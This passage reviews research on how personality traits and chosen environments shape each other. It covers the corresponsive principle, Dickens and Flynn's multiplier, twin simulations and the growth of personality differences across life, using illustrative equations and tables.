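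Nieß and Zacher had good reasons to expect extraversion to predict promotion and to rise afterwards, since managers have to meet people and take the lead. It did neither, so a plausible trait does not always show the expected pattern. This is consistent with the corresponsive principle, because a trait that does not lead people into a job has no special reason to change there. But four of the five traits in this study match the principle only because they neither predicted promotion nor changed afterwards.

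Nieß and Zacher also describe a study of German military service by Jackson and colleagues (2012). Young people who were less agreeable, less neurotic and less open were more likely to join the military after school. Five years after their service, those who had joined were less agreeable than a comparison group. Average agreeableness rises with age, so ordinary growing up cannot explain their lower agreeableness.

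In the military study, low agreeableness, low neuroticism and low openness all led people into the military, but Nieß and Zacher report a lasting difference only in agreeableness, in the direction the principle predicts. If the other two traits did not change, military life deepened one of the three traits that led people into it. This supports the claim that experience deepens some of the traits behind it, but the match is much looser than the 79 per cent in New Zealand.

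### Friends who get into trouble

*Personality and peer groups in adolescence* tests this question in Minnesota twins without relying on self-reports alone. Teachers rated the twins' personalities at ages 11, 14 and 17, and the twins described their friends.

The researchers used a model that splits each score into a person's usual level over the three ages and her departure from that level at a particular age. They tested whether a departure in personality predicts a later departure in the kind of friends she has, and the reverse. For example, they tested whether a girl who was less careful than usual for her at 11 had more antisocial friends than usual for her at 14. The figures below are standardised, so 1 would mean a one-for-one link.

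| Trait | Trait at 11 and antisocial friends at 14 | Antisocial friends at 14 and trait at 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotionality | +0.13 | +0.17 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Agreeableness | −0.26 | −0.22 |
| Extraversion | 0.00 | +0.02 |

Careless, disagreeable and moody children tended to find friends who broke rules and got into fights, and teenagers with such friends became more careless, disagreeable and moody. Extraversion neither led children to these friends nor changed because of them. The effects occurred over successive periods, so the friends at 14 came before the personality at 17.

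Antisocial friends at 11 had no detectable effect on personality at 14. This may be because few children had any. The average score for friends' antisocial behaviour at 11 was 10.6, on a scale that starts at 9. From 14 to 17, personality influenced friends less than before, perhaps because teenagers settle into groups that are harder to leave.

The results for well-behaved friends fit the corresponsive principle less well. All four traits at 11 predicted having more friends at 14 who studied hard and got on with teachers. By 17, those friends had measurably raised only agreeableness, by 0.15. The estimates for the other three traits were in the expected direction but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Friends who get into trouble may change teenagers more than well-behaved friends do.

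The model measures departures from each person's usual level, so it cannot show whether differences between teenagers' usual levels grow. Those usual levels are strongly related, at −0.49 for agreeableness and antisocial friends, but we cannot tell from the model which causes which. The model also fitted the data poorly for that pair, which makes the largest selection effect in the table the least certain.

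### Jobs and the claim that traits do not respond

Five-factor theory, developed by the psychologists Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, contradicts the second half of the principle. It treats traits as basic tendencies that influence people's experiences but are not influenced by them. On this view, anxious people may end up in bad jobs, but bad jobs do not make anyone more anxious in the long run. Roberts and colleagues agree that traits influence which experiences people have, but argue that the theory should also include the effect of experience on traits.

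Researchers have used a 2010 study by Sutin and Costa to support opposing views on whether jobs change personality. Le and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do, because the prestige and psychological demands of work were associated with changes in extraversion, but Sutin and Costa discussed their results as support for five-factor theory. Le and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Sutin and others, in which people with higher incomes became less neurotic and more extraverted over ten years.

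A few links between jobs and later traits are weak evidence for the principle, so both sides can find support. When researchers compare several features of jobs with five traits, some links will appear by chance and others through measurement error. Stronger support requires the changes to follow the selection effects more closely than chance and error would make them. They did in the New Zealand data, but the results do not rule out five-factor theory for the many pairs of job features and traits in which selection was strong and the change was small.

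Two other results support the sceptics. In the large surveys on life events, a new job raised conscientiousness by only 0.05 standard deviations on average, although that average may hide jobs with opposite effects. From middle age onwards, the differences between Swedish twins mostly held steady or narrowed, whereas deepening would have widened them.

Nieß and Zacher mention a study by Wille and De Fruyt in which personality and occupation influenced each other over 15 years. This supports the corresponsive principle only if the occupations strengthened the same traits that led people into them.

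### Power over other people

Power is the clearest case against the principle, although Roberts and colleagues originally illustrated it with socially dominant people who get high-status work and become more dominant there. Wood and Harms (2017), in *Evidence of Non-Corresponsive Causal Relationships Between Personality Traits and Social Power*, argue that the traits that help people gain power differ from the traits that power strengthens.

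The study followed members of four fraternities and three sororities, which are student social clubs, at the University of Illinois. Of the 364 students who took part at the start, 181 answered again a year later. Each student rated other members' influence in the club from 1 to 7. The researchers measured a student's power by averaging these ratings, typically from more than 30 people, so the measure did not depend on the student's own opinion of themselves. The averages were very reliable, but the order of members changed noticeably over the year, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two occasions.

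Students described their own personalities with 59 adjectives, once in general and once as members of the club, and a few other members described them too. Wood and Harms then measured how agentic each description was, meaning directed at a person's own goals (energetic, assertive), and how communal it was, meaning directed at getting on with others (cooperative, kind).

Agentic students tended to have more power at any one time, but communal traits better predicted who would gain power over the following year. Having power may also have made people more agentic. The study suggests that much of powerful people's assertiveness develops after they gain power. A researcher who measured personality and power only once would miss this and conclude that assertive people rise to power.

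Wood and Harms explain this by noting that the members of a club decide who gets influence. Members give it to people who seem likely to help everyone else, so being cooperative helps a person gain it. Once she has influence, she can pursue what she wants with less risk, so she becomes bolder. In the terms of the invented table, considerateness would resemble a trait that leads people into an environment which then strengthens a different trait.

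The study has clear weaknesses. Half of the students (183) did not take part the second time. Of these, 67 were no longer members of their club, and 116 were still members but did not answer. Less communal members were slightly more likely to leave. The measures of agency and communion correlated at about 0.8, because the research assistants rated many of the adjectives as both agentic and communal, so it is hard to separate their effects. A year is also a short time for personality to change.

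The Dunedin results show the opposite pattern. Forceful 18-year-olds were more likely to have resource power at 26 (0.11), meaning a formal say over hiring and pay, and sociable ones were not (−0.01 for social closeness). But a boss grants that kind of power, whereas influence in a club depends on the opinion of people who have known a member for months or years. Wood and Harms cite research in which people liked narcissists at first but less after several weeks. A forceful candidate may therefore do well in an interview with a stranger but badly in a vote among housemates.

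Wood and Harms also describe cases that do fit, including a study of workers in eastern Germany. Workers who took more initiative gained more freedom in their jobs, and those who gained freedom took more initiative. A worker can gain freedom partly by acting on her own ideas, and the freedom then gives her more chances to do so. The same behaviour gets her the environment and is rewarded within it. When other people control entry to a position, they may reward one kind of behaviour while the position itself rewards another. If this explanation is right, the principle should hold better for surroundings that people choose or create for themselves than for positions that others must give them.

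## The feedback loop in numbers

If selling kitchens makes the saleswoman more outgoing, she may look for a livelier showroom next, which could change her again. Each step is small, so the effect over thirty years depends on whether the steps add up or fade. Two equations show when each happens. They use invented numbers for illustration and leave out luck and everything that changes with age.

Let x(t) be a person's distance from the average on a trait in year t, and e(t) the distance of her surroundings from the average, both in standard deviations. For extraversion, a positive e(t) means her surroundings are livelier than average.

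e(t) = b·x(t)

x(t+1) = g + a·x(t) + c·e(t)

The first equation is the selection effect. If b is 0.3, a woman whose extraversion is one standard deviation above average lives in surroundings 0.3 standard deviations livelier than average. The second equation adds up three influences on next year's trait:

- g is a constant innate pull, such as the lasting effect of her genes.
- a is the share of this year's deviation that she carries over to next year.
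- c is the socialisation effect, the amount that a year in surroundings one standard deviation above average adds to the trait.

### Where the trait settles

Suppose her surroundings have no effect on her (c = 0), a is 0.8, and g is 0.1. Each year she loses a fifth of her deviation and gains 0.1. The loss and the gain balance at 0.5, because a fifth of 0.5 is 0.1. If a year abroad lifts her to 1.5, she will be at 1.3 a year later, 1.14 the year after, and eventually back near 0.5. This resting level, g/(1 − a), is her set point.

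If her surroundings do affect her, we can put the first equation into the second:

x(t+1) = g + (a + bc)·x(t)

At the resting level, x is the same in both years, so x = g + (a + bc)·x, which gives:

x = g / (1 − a − bc)

This holds only while a + bc is below 1. Otherwise each year's deviation leads to one at least as large the next year, and the trait never settles. Dividing the resting level with the loop by the level without it gives the amplification factor:

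(1 − a) / (1 − a − bc)

The table keeps a at 0.8 and g at 0.1.

| b (selection) | c (socialisation) | bc | Resting level | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | None | No limit |

In the last row, the saleswoman would become more extraverted by 0.1 standard deviations every year for the rest of her life. Above 0.2, her gains would get larger each year. Nobody's personality changes this way, so either real loops are weaker or their effects shrink at the extremes, because there is a limit to how lively a job can be.

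The loop multiplies differences between people by the same factor. If the saleswoman's sister has a g of −0.1, the two women settle one standard deviation apart without the loop, 1.08 apart with the weak loop in the second row, and 2 apart with the strong loop in the third.

The weak loop is closer to the evidence. In the New Zealand study of young workers, alienation at 18 correlated at −0.32 with occupational attainment at 26, and the coefficient for attainment and change in alienation was −0.17. That change had up to eight years to build up. If a is 0.8, constant surroundings add c in the first year, 80 per cent of that remains when the next c is added, and so on, for a total of about 4.2c after eight years. This puts c at about 0.04, or about 0.09 if the participants had been in their jobs for only two years. With b at 0.32, these values give an amplification of between 1.07 and 1.17,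 and measurement error may have inflated even these estimates. A c of 0.2 would have produced a coefficient of about 0.83, three times the largest in the study's results table.

Research on siblings also suggests that c is small. *Simulated nonlinear genetic and environmental dynamics of complex traits* describes a meta-analysis of measured differences between siblings' environments, in which each difference had a negligible effect. But a niche consists of many such differences, and c represents all of them together.

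### Only a closed loop amplifies

The amplification depends on the product of b and c, so both effects have to involve the same trait. If we use the invented figures for sales work from the previous section for b and c, and set a to 0.8, extraversion has a b of 0.20 and a c of 0.10, which gives an amplification of 1.11. For conscientiousness, c is also 0.10 but b is zero, so the amplification is exactly 1.

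For agreeableness, b is 0.15 and c is −0.10, so their product is negative and the factor falls to 0.93. Friendly people who go into sales end up closer to the average than they would have if the job had not affected them. A strong selection effect can therefore reduce the differences between people.

### What pulls the trait back

Now suppose that nothing pulls the trait towards a particular level. Then g is zero and a is 1, so people carry over the whole of their deviation and the equation becomes:

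x(t+1) = (1 + bc)·x(t)

With the weak loop, where bc is 0.015, the deviation grows by 1.5 per cent a year and doubles in about 47 years. A girl half a standard deviation above average at sixteen would be a full standard deviation above it at sixty-three. When a was 0.8, the same loop never added more than about 8 per cent. With the strong loop, the deviation would double in just over seven years and reach nearly ninety times its original size after 47, which is absurd.

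The amplification depends much more on how slowly a trait drifts back than on how carefully people choose jobs and friends that match it. If we keep a at 0.8 and c at 0.05 but raise b from 0.3 to 1, so that people's surroundings match their traits completely, the amplification rises only from 1.08 to 1.33. If we leave b at 0.3 and raise a to 0.95, it rises to 1.43. At a = 0.98 it is 4, and at a = 0.985 the trait has no resting level.

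In the survey, most changes after life events were negligible more than two years later, which suggests that something pulls traits back toward their earlier levels. This finding does not show whether the pull comes from people's genes or from surroundings that make the same demands on everybody.

A loop with a resting level can also deepen a trait in youth and only maintain it later. Suppose the saleswoman is at 0.5 when she leaves home at sixteen, and the strong loop starts then because she can now choose her own surroundings. Each year she moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards her new resting level of 1.0.

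| Age | Deviation from the average |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 |
| 26 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.94 |
| 46 | 0.98 |

A psychologist who tested her at 16 and 26 would conclude that her surroundings were intensifying the trait, while one who tested her at 36 and 46 would conclude that they were only maintaining it, even though a, b, c and g are the same throughout. If she moved at 46 to a job and a circle of friends that were average in every way, and stayed there, she would fall back to 0.66 within five years. The study of Swedish twins that favoured maintenance over intensification began at age 36, so it cannot rule out a loop that had most of its effect before then.

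### Dickens and Flynn's multiplier

Dickens and Flynn (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, used a loop of this kind to explain a puzzle about IQ. Twin and adoption studies suggested that genes accounted for about 75 per cent of the differences in adult IQ, which seemed to leave little room for the environment. But Flynn had found in 1987 that in many countries each generation outscored the last by 9 to 20 points, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

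*What is g?*, a set of lecture slides (Dickens, 2008), sets out the psychologist Arthur Jensen's 1973 calculation of how much the environment could explain differences in IQ. If the environment accounts for 25 per cent of the variance in IQ, an environment one standard deviation better raises IQ by half a standard deviation (the square root of 0.25). IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a gain of 15 points requires an environment two standard deviations better.

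Jensen applied this reasoning to the 15-point gap between the average scores of white and black Americans and argued that environment alone could not plausibly explain it. Flynn applied it to generations, where it implied that gains that had already happened were impossible. For a gain of 20 points, the average environment would have to be 2.7 standard deviations better than the previous generation's, a level that fewer than one in 200 people in the earlier generation would have enjoyed. In a summary of their paper, Flynn and Dickens (2001) put the figure at one in a thousand.

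Jensen's calculation assumes that people's genes and environments are uncorrelated. Dickens and Flynn dropped that assumption and let ability affect the environment:

M(t) = h·G + k·E(t)

E(t) = s·M(t−1) + u(t)

Here M is measured ability, G is genetic endowment, E is the environment and u is any influence on the environment other than the person's own ability. The letters h, k and s give the strength of each effect. This is the earlier illustration with a = 0, because ability carries over from one year to the next only through the environment. A lasting advantage grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ks), which Dickens and Flynn call a multiplier.

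Their example is basketball. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average plays a little better, so he enjoys the game more and plays more often. He improves, gets into the school team and receives professional coaching. Twin studies would attribute the practice and coaching to his genes, as they do with other niches.

A child without the genetic advantage can get the same start. In *What is g?*, an earlier draft paper with the same title as the slides, Dickens (2007) imagines a boy whose next-door neighbour is a basketball fanatic. The boy could go through the same cycle of practice and coaching, but the neighbour may move away, and then the cycle tends to reverse. Genes stay with a person for life, so their effects are fully multiplied more often than those of lucky circumstances.

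Suppose ks is 0.75, so the multiplier is 4. A permanent improvement in a child's surroundings that directly adds three IQ points eventually adds twelve. If the improvement lasts a single year, the three points shrink to 2.25 a year later and to less than one after four years. Dickens and Flynn use this to explain why enrichment programmes for poor children raise IQ at first but the gains fade after the children leave. They thought such programmes could have lasting effects by teaching children to keep seeking demanding experiences on their own, which in the earlier illustration would mean raising b rather than x.

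A change that reaches a whole society is as persistent as a person's genes, so its effect is multiplied in full. The effect may be larger still, because other people are part of everyone's environment. When television made basketball popular, more people played, and a few learnt to shoot with either hand. Others copied them, which raised the standard for everyone. Dickens and Flynn call this the "social multiplier". They calculated that plausible initial changes in the environment could raise average IQ by 20 points in one generation.

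The social multiplier could explain why a whole generation becomes more outgoing, but only the individual multiplier bears on the corresponsive principle.

### Objections to the multiplier

John Loehlin, one of the three geneticists behind the 1977 scheme of gene–environment correlation, objected that the equations contain no memory. Viadero (2002), in *Researchers*, reports Loehlin's example of a child who learns to ride a bicycle at five and does not ride again until twenty. In the model, the 20-year-old would have to learn from scratch. Dickens answered that he had kept the model simple on purpose and that more detail would not change its overall dynamics much.

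Without carry-over, a loop with a bc of 0.5 settles at a resting level and doubles a trait. If the carry-over, a, is 0.8 and bc is still 0.5, the deviation grows by 30 per cent a year, which no ability does. With that carry-over, the loop can still double a trait, but only if bc is 0.1. The loop's overall behaviour survives, as Dickens said, but estimating the strength of the effects requires knowing how much people retain. Dickens and Flynn later replied that IQ is not persistent enough to cause the problem Loehlin described.

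Rowe and Rodgers (2002), in *Expanding variance and the case of historical changes in IQ means*, raised a different objection to Dickens and Flynn's models. Average IQ rose by about 0.33 points a year during the twentieth century. The models typically imply large changes in the spread of scores as well, but no substantial change occurred.

Whether this objection holds depends on what caused the rise. In the illustration with the strong loop, adding 0.05 to everyone's g raises every resting level by 0.5 and leaves the differences between people unchanged. The spread widens only if b or c increases, for example because schools sort children more strictly by ability. Dickens and Flynn replied that the correlation between IQ and environment had not grown much, so the spread did not have to widen.

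Later critics objected that Dickens and Flynn had no evidence that the correlation between genes and environments is large or increases with age. *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn* (2016) answers that the growing heritability of IQ is such evidence. But direct genetic effects would explain that growth equally well, and the heritability of personality does not grow. The psychologist Robert Sternberg told Viadero that the theory was "as good an explanation as any" but that researchers had little basis for choosing among the many explanations.

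Dickens's 2007 draft extends the model to several abilities. A tall boy who plays a lot of basketball also gets better at dribbling and passing, although height does not help much with either. Those skills then help him get onto better teams. Skills that were unrelated become correlated because the same surroundings develop all of them. Dickens argues that general intelligence could arise this way, without a common cause in the brain.

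The corresponsive principle would need an amendment in such a case. Height gets the boy into the game, and the game improves his dribbling but cannot make him taller. When one environment affects several traits that all help people enter it, the strength of the loop is the sum of b times c across those traits. In the student clubs at the University of Illinois, considerate members gained influence, which may have made them more assertive. These effects form a loop only if assertiveness then brings more influence.

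### Twins who drift apart

Dickens and Flynn were mainly interested in averages. Beam and Turkheimer (2013), in *Phenotype–environment correlations in longitudinal twin models*, applied the same idea to differences within families. They simulated an unnamed trait in 1,000 pairs of identical twins and 1,000 pairs of fraternal twins on five occasions. At the start, genes, shared environment and non-shared environment each accounted for a third of the variance.

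From the second occasion on, each twin's non-shared environment depended partly on how she had differed from her co-twin on the previous occasion. For example, if one sister was moodier, she ended up with moodier friends. The strength of this effect, b in the illustration, was 0.10 in one simulation and 0.40 in the other. The rest of the non-shared environment was determined by chance, anew on each occasion.

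On average, identical twins did not grow more different in either simulation. One twin could be luckier than the other, and that luck affected her next surroundings. But with the effect at 0.40, the correlation between a twin's surroundings on the first occasion and her later surroundings fell from 0.41 after one step to 0.16 after two and 0.03 after four.

Fraternal twins also differ in their genes, and those differences persist. At 0.40, the correlation between the genetic and environmental differences within fraternal pairs rose from zero to 0.28 on the second occasion and to 0.42 by the fifth. The twins became less alike, and the standard deviation of their scores rose from 1.01 to 1.13. At 0.10, the final correlation was 0.08.

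The simulated loop also levels off. Here the environment counts fully towards the score (c = 1), and scores carry over from one occasion to the next only through the environment. A genetic difference of one point between fraternal twins becomes a score difference of 1.4 points on the second occasion, 1.56 on the third and 1.65 by the fifth, approaching a limit of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. Most of the divergence happens early, as it does for the saleswoman.

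A researcher who did not know about the loop would have wrongly concluded that the direct effect of genes had grown. Doubling the gap between the two twin correlations gives a heritability of 0.32 on the first occasion and 0.47 on the fifth, although that effect never changed. Beam and Turkheimer also fitted the standard twin model, which assumes that genes and environments are uncorrelated, to the same data. The model fitted well despite the loop, so a good fit is not evidence that a loop is absent. Its estimate of genetic variance rose from 0.37 to 0.70, and its estimate of the shared environment fell from 0.31 to 0.10.

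Twins' scores on disordered eating follow the pattern. In a study that Beam and Turkheimer cite, the correlation was 0.08 higher at age 17 than at age 11 for identical twins and 0.29 lower for fraternal twins. The simulation shows only that a feedback loop could produce such a change, since genes that begin to act at puberty would also make fraternal twins less alike.

In the simulation, only the difference between a twin and her co-twin affects her surroundings, so two equally sociable identical twins gain nothing from being sociable. In real life, both would look for company, which should widen the gap between their family and others. Shared environment also makes up a third of the variance in the simulation but almost none of it in the Big Five, so the estimated shared environment for those traits can hardly fall.

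Beam and Turkheimer also note that differences in intelligence between twins hardly persist from one test to the next in childhood but persist almost completely in adulthood. In the illustration, a would therefore rise with age, perhaps close to 1. A loop can widen differences most when they persist, so if adults with such stable differences still don't drift apart, b or c must have become very small.

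To find out whether real twins behave like the simulated ones, researchers have to estimate the trait's effect on later environments directly. Beam, Turkheimer and colleagues (2015), in *Twin differentiation of cognitive ability through phenotype to environment transmission*, used the Louisville Twin Study because it had tested the same twins' cognitive ability many times. Dolan, de Kort and colleagues (2014), in *GE Covariance Through Phenotype to Environment Transmission*, calculated how likely such a study is to detect the effect. The chances are very poor if the model includes genes, shared environment and non-shared environment, but good if it leaves out the shared environment. Personality should therefore be one of the easier traits in which to detect a loop, provided that researchers test the same twins repeatedly.

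## Do differences between people grow over life?

A loop that strongly amplified traits would make people more different as they aged. In the earlier illustration of a strong loop, the gap between any two people eventually doubles, and most of the widening comes in the first ten or twenty years after they start choosing their own surroundings.

Fraternal twins would also drift apart, as they did in Beam and Turkheimer's simulation, while identical twins would drift much less.

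Heritability might rise as well, but this prediction is weaker. A drama club can make a girl more sociable whether her sociability came from her genes or from a lucky friendship at eight. If the club enlarges both kinds of difference equally, the genetic share of the variance stays the same. Heritability rises only if genetic differences feed the loop for longer than differences due to luck, as Dickens argued they usually do.

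### The spread of traits from childhood to middle age

Psychologists studied averages and rank order for decades before they paid much attention to spread. One reason, according to Mõttus, Briley and colleagues (2019) in *Kids Becoming Less Alike*, is that researchers often convert scores to norms for each age, which gives every age group the same spread and hides any change in spread.

In 2016 Mõttus and others compared age groups in Estonia, the Czech Republic and Russia, using self-ratings and ratings by people who knew the participants. Big Five scores varied about as much among people aged 16 to 20 as among those aged 21 to 25, and about as much at 20 to 30 as at 50 to 60. If the corresponsive loop were still strong in adulthood, the older adults should have differed from one another more than the younger ones did.

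In a 2017 study, parents rated children on the Big Five traits and activity level. Differences between the children did grow from early childhood to early adolescence and then levelled off for every trait except extraversion. Ratings by Russian parents mostly showed the same pattern.

The widening was sometimes one-sided. Average activity fell with age, partly because some children became much less active while others stayed as active as before. The corresponsive principle instead suggests that active children become more active and quiet ones quieter.

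The 2019 study used twins from Texas, most of them aged 8 to 18. It included 2,640 self-ratings and 2,456 ratings by parents. The table shows the change in variance between ages 8 and 18.

| Trait | Children's own ratings | Parents' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +74% | +23% |
| Conscientiousness | +30% | +28% |
| Neuroticism | +28% | +21% |
| Agreeableness | +17% | +32% |
| Openness | −2% | +46% |

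Children and parents disagree about which traits spread out most, but in both columns variance rose by about 30 per cent on average. The standard deviation therefore grew by about 14 per cent. If the loop caused all of this growth, it amplified differences by a factor of about 1.14 over ten years, much closer to the weak loop in the earlier illustration (1.08) than to the strong one (2). But the loop could have been stronger if other forces made children more alike, or if constant measurement error made the percentage change look smaller.

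Some of the widening may not be a change in personality, because older children have more ways to show what they are like and parents have more behavior to judge by. Young children also differ considerably in how readily they agree with any statement, which inflates the spread of their scores, but this is a smaller concern because Mõttus and colleagues corrected for it.

Niche-picking does not easily explain when personality differences grow. In the 2017 study, most of the growth came before middle adolescence, when parents and schools still decide where children spend their days. If people's choices drove the growth, it should be fastest after they leave home. Height differences also grow during childhood, without niche-picking.

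### Which part of the variance grows

Twin data can help here, because different explanations predict growth in different parts of the variance.

| Why traits might spread out | Genetic variance | Non-shared environmental variance |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and evoked surroundings deepen traits | Rises | No particular change |
| Traits mature from within, as five-factor theory holds | Rises | Falls |
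| Chance experiences accumulate | Stays the same or falls | Rises |
| Surroundings act on the trait, whatever its source | Rises in proportion | Rises in proportion |

In the Texas twins, genetic variance accounted for most of the growth in differences, and non-shared environmental variance hardly changed. For conscientiousness, the fitted trends imply that heritability rose between ages 8 and 18 from 22 to 39 per cent in the children's own ratings, and from 22 to 30 per cent in their parents' ratings. The individual estimates are imprecise, and the data come mostly from comparing children of different ages rather than following the same children over time.

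This result fits the corresponsive principle best, but it does not rule out the idea that traits mature from within. Much of the non-shared environmental variance is measurement error, and there is no reason to expect that error to shrink as children mature.

The kind of genetic variance that grew is also puzzling, because a simple feedback loop would mostly enlarge additive differences. Most of the variance that grew was non-additive, meaning that it came from combinations of gene variants. Identical twins correlated at 0.27 to 0.51 and fraternal twins at only −0.15 to 0.12, far less than half as much.

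Niche-picking could still produce such a pattern if environments select for combinations of traits. Suppose the lead in the school play goes to girls who are both sociable and calm. Identical twins will usually either both have this combination or both lack it, while a fraternal twin may be sociable but nervous and so miss out on the experience. Mõttus and colleagues mention both this kind of process and genes that become active at puberty, and they conclude that only studies that follow twins over time can decide between the two explanations.

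### Heritability in personality and in intelligence

A larger body of evidence suggests the opposite. Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014), in *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development*, pooled 24 longitudinal studies with 21,057 pairs of twins and other siblings. Heritability fell with age, as it did in the same researchers' 2017 figures. Most of the drop came before age 15, when heritability fell by about 1.3 percentage points a year.

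Part of the conflict comes from who rated the children. Most studies of young children use parents' ratings, while most studies of older children use self-ratings. When Briley and Tucker-Drob left out parents' ratings, the fall in heritability flattened. Mõttus and colleagues also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Kandler and Papendick, mostly of self-ratings from age nine onward, in which heritability rose through childhood and adolescence for every trait except agreeableness. Kandler (2020), who combined data on 7,026 twins aged 14 to 90 from four countries, described the findings as inconsistent.

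Heritability is also a ratio, so it can fall while genetic differences grow. If genes account for 0.5 units of variance and everything else for another 0.5, heritability is 50 per cent. If the genetic part grows to 0.6 and the rest to 0.7, heritability falls to 46 per cent.

Findings on intelligence fit the loop better. Its heritability rises from about 40 per cent in childhood to more than 60 per cent in adulthood, according to *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*. The Louisville Twin Study found the rise in the 1970s, and later studies have consistently replicated it.

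Raising heritability from 40 to 60 per cent through genetic variance alone would require that variance to grow from 4 units to 9, with the remaining variance fixed at 6. The genetic part of each person's score would then be 1.5 times as far from the average, which a moderate loop could achieve. Heritability would rise just as much if the genetic variance stayed at 4 units and the influence of the home faded, cutting the remaining variance from 6 units to about 2.7. Researchers cannot use IQ scores to distinguish these cases, because test makers set the standard deviation at 15 points for every age.

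Schools may explain part of the contrast between ability and personality. They test ability every year and give the best pupils harder work, a form of selection they don't apply to traits such as agreeableness.

### Swedish twins after thirty-five

Beam and Sharp studied the Swedish twins separately in middle age (36 to 56) and older age (56 to 91). Fraternal pairs, which a strong loop should have made less alike, tended to keep their differences or grow more alike, as identical pairs did. They reported this in a short conference abstract without effect sizes, so it is unclear how much more alike the twins became.

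*Person-Environment Transaction Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, the preprint on the same twins, gives niche-picking a somewhat larger role. Its model lets each score depend on the previous one, adds new influences at every occasion, and includes a term for the effect of a person's trait on their later environment. With that term, niche-picking partly explained why people stayed the same in neuroticism in both middle and older age, in openness only in middle age, and in extraversion only in older age.

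There is no obvious reason for openness to depend on surroundings at 45 but not at 70, which makes this pattern harder to believe. With three traits and two periods, some of the differences could be due to chance. In both analyses, lasting genetic and environmental differences accounted for much of the continuity.

Even if the twins grew less alike before age 36, these results and the comparisons of spread make it unlikely that a feedback loop keeps amplifying differences throughout adult life.

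### Why stability does not settle the matter

In *Personality stability and change: A meta-analysis of longitudinal studies*, Bleidorn and colleagues (2022) analyzed rank-order stability in 178,503 people, using only studies published since 2005. Their results are consistent with earlier syntheses. It is less certain whether stability falls in old age. In *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) point out that studies have not consistently found the pattern many psychologists expect, in which stability rises until midlife and later declines.

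Briley and Tucker-Drob give the most detailed account of where stability comes from. In their fitted curve, the correlation between tests taken about five and a half years apart is 0.55 at age 15 and 0.64 at 30, with a ceiling of 0.71. They estimate that genes contribute about 0.36 to this correlation at every age. The environment's contribution rises from almost nothing in early childhood to about 0.27 by age 30, so it accounts for most of the increase.

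That fits the idea that people settle into lasting jobs, marriages and friendships, which then keep them as they are. It also fits the idea that the effects of earlier experiences last, whatever people's surroundings are now.

The correlations cannot distinguish between these, as an example shows. Suppose people in one town keep 95 per cent of their distance from the average each year, and their surroundings have no effect on them. People in another town would keep only 85 per cent on their own, but the surroundings they choose restore the other 10 points. In both towns, chance also shifts everybody's score a little each year. The correlation between tests is then 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, over ten years and 0.21 over thirty in both towns. Both figures are close to those that Bleidorn and colleagues report for real people over similar periods.

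The towns differ only when something interferes with people's choices. If everyone has to live in average surroundings for five years, people in the first town keep 77 per cent of their original distance from the average, and people in the second keep 44 per cent. Researchers can therefore detect a loop that maintains traits when people lose the surroundings they chose, but they rarely see that happen to a large group at once.

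### What may hold the loop in check

Set points are the most direct limit on the growth of differences between people. Most personality changes after life events fade, which is evidence for set points, as is the stability of the genetic part of personality. Briley and Tucker-Drob estimate that the correlation between people's genetic standing on a trait at two times is about 0.55 in infancy and reaches 1 at around age 30.

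If people's ranking on the genetic part of personality never changed after 30, the correlation between two adult tests should not fall below about 0.36, however far apart the tests were. But Bleidorn and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.2 over thirty years or more. Some of those people may have been young when they took the first test, or the genetic ranking may change too slowly to detect over five years.

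The environmental part also becomes more stable with age. After correction for measurement error, its correlation over five and a half years is 0.52 at age 15, 0.69 at 30 and 0.88 at 60. Older people therefore seem to keep the effects of experience rather than return to an inborn level. Set points may keep personality stable, but they can change and need not be genetic.

Shared roles and norms could make people more alike, as a fixed opening time does with careful and careless employees. Most young adults become more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, and Bleidorn and colleagues report that this holds across generations, both sexes and, to some degree, cultures. But the average level of these traits can rise without the differences between people shrinking.

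Mõttus and colleagues suggest that pressures from adult roles and norms may make people more alike, but they did not test the idea. If adult roles made people much more alike, fifty-year-olds should differ from one another less than twenty-year-olds do, but in the 2016 comparison they did not. Norms and the corresponsive loop may cancel each other out, but a simpler explanation is that both are weak. Trait change also varies most between people in young adulthood, when many of them take on similar roles.

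Other people can also resist a trait instead of rewarding it. In the filmed conversations, the teenagers' genes influenced their own anger but not their mothers' anger in return, and the student clubs in Illinois gave influence to cooperative members. Neither study measured whether this resistance made anyone's traits less extreme.

Limited choice is the last factor that slows the growth of differences. The comparisons between generations, such as the one of Norwegian men's schooling, gave mixed results and did not cover personality. Experiments on animals can vary choice directly and can use genetically identical subjects.

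### Mice and fish without genetic differences

In 2013 Freund and colleagues put genetically identical mice together in a large enclosure that they were free to explore. Their behaviour came to differ over time. Chance encounters gave each mouse a different experience of the same enclosure.

*What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, a review, reports that the way each mouse roamed accounted for 20 per cent of the differences between mice in the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The review concludes that the cause must lie in the part of the environment that depends on the animal's own actions. This is close to niche-picking, although the correlation does not show that the new neurons made a mouse roam more.

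A later experiment, *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, tracked 38 female mice with radio tags for twelve weeks and again found that their differences in roaming grew. Most either kept roaming widely or gradually roamed less, and only six roamed more over time. As with children's activity, the differences seem to have grown mainly because some individuals declined while others stayed the same.

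Clones can become different without any loop, however. Suppose that they start out identical, that luck adds one unit of variance each week, and that each animal keeps 80 per cent of its distance from the average. The variance follows this rule:

V(t+1) = 0.8² × V(t) + 1

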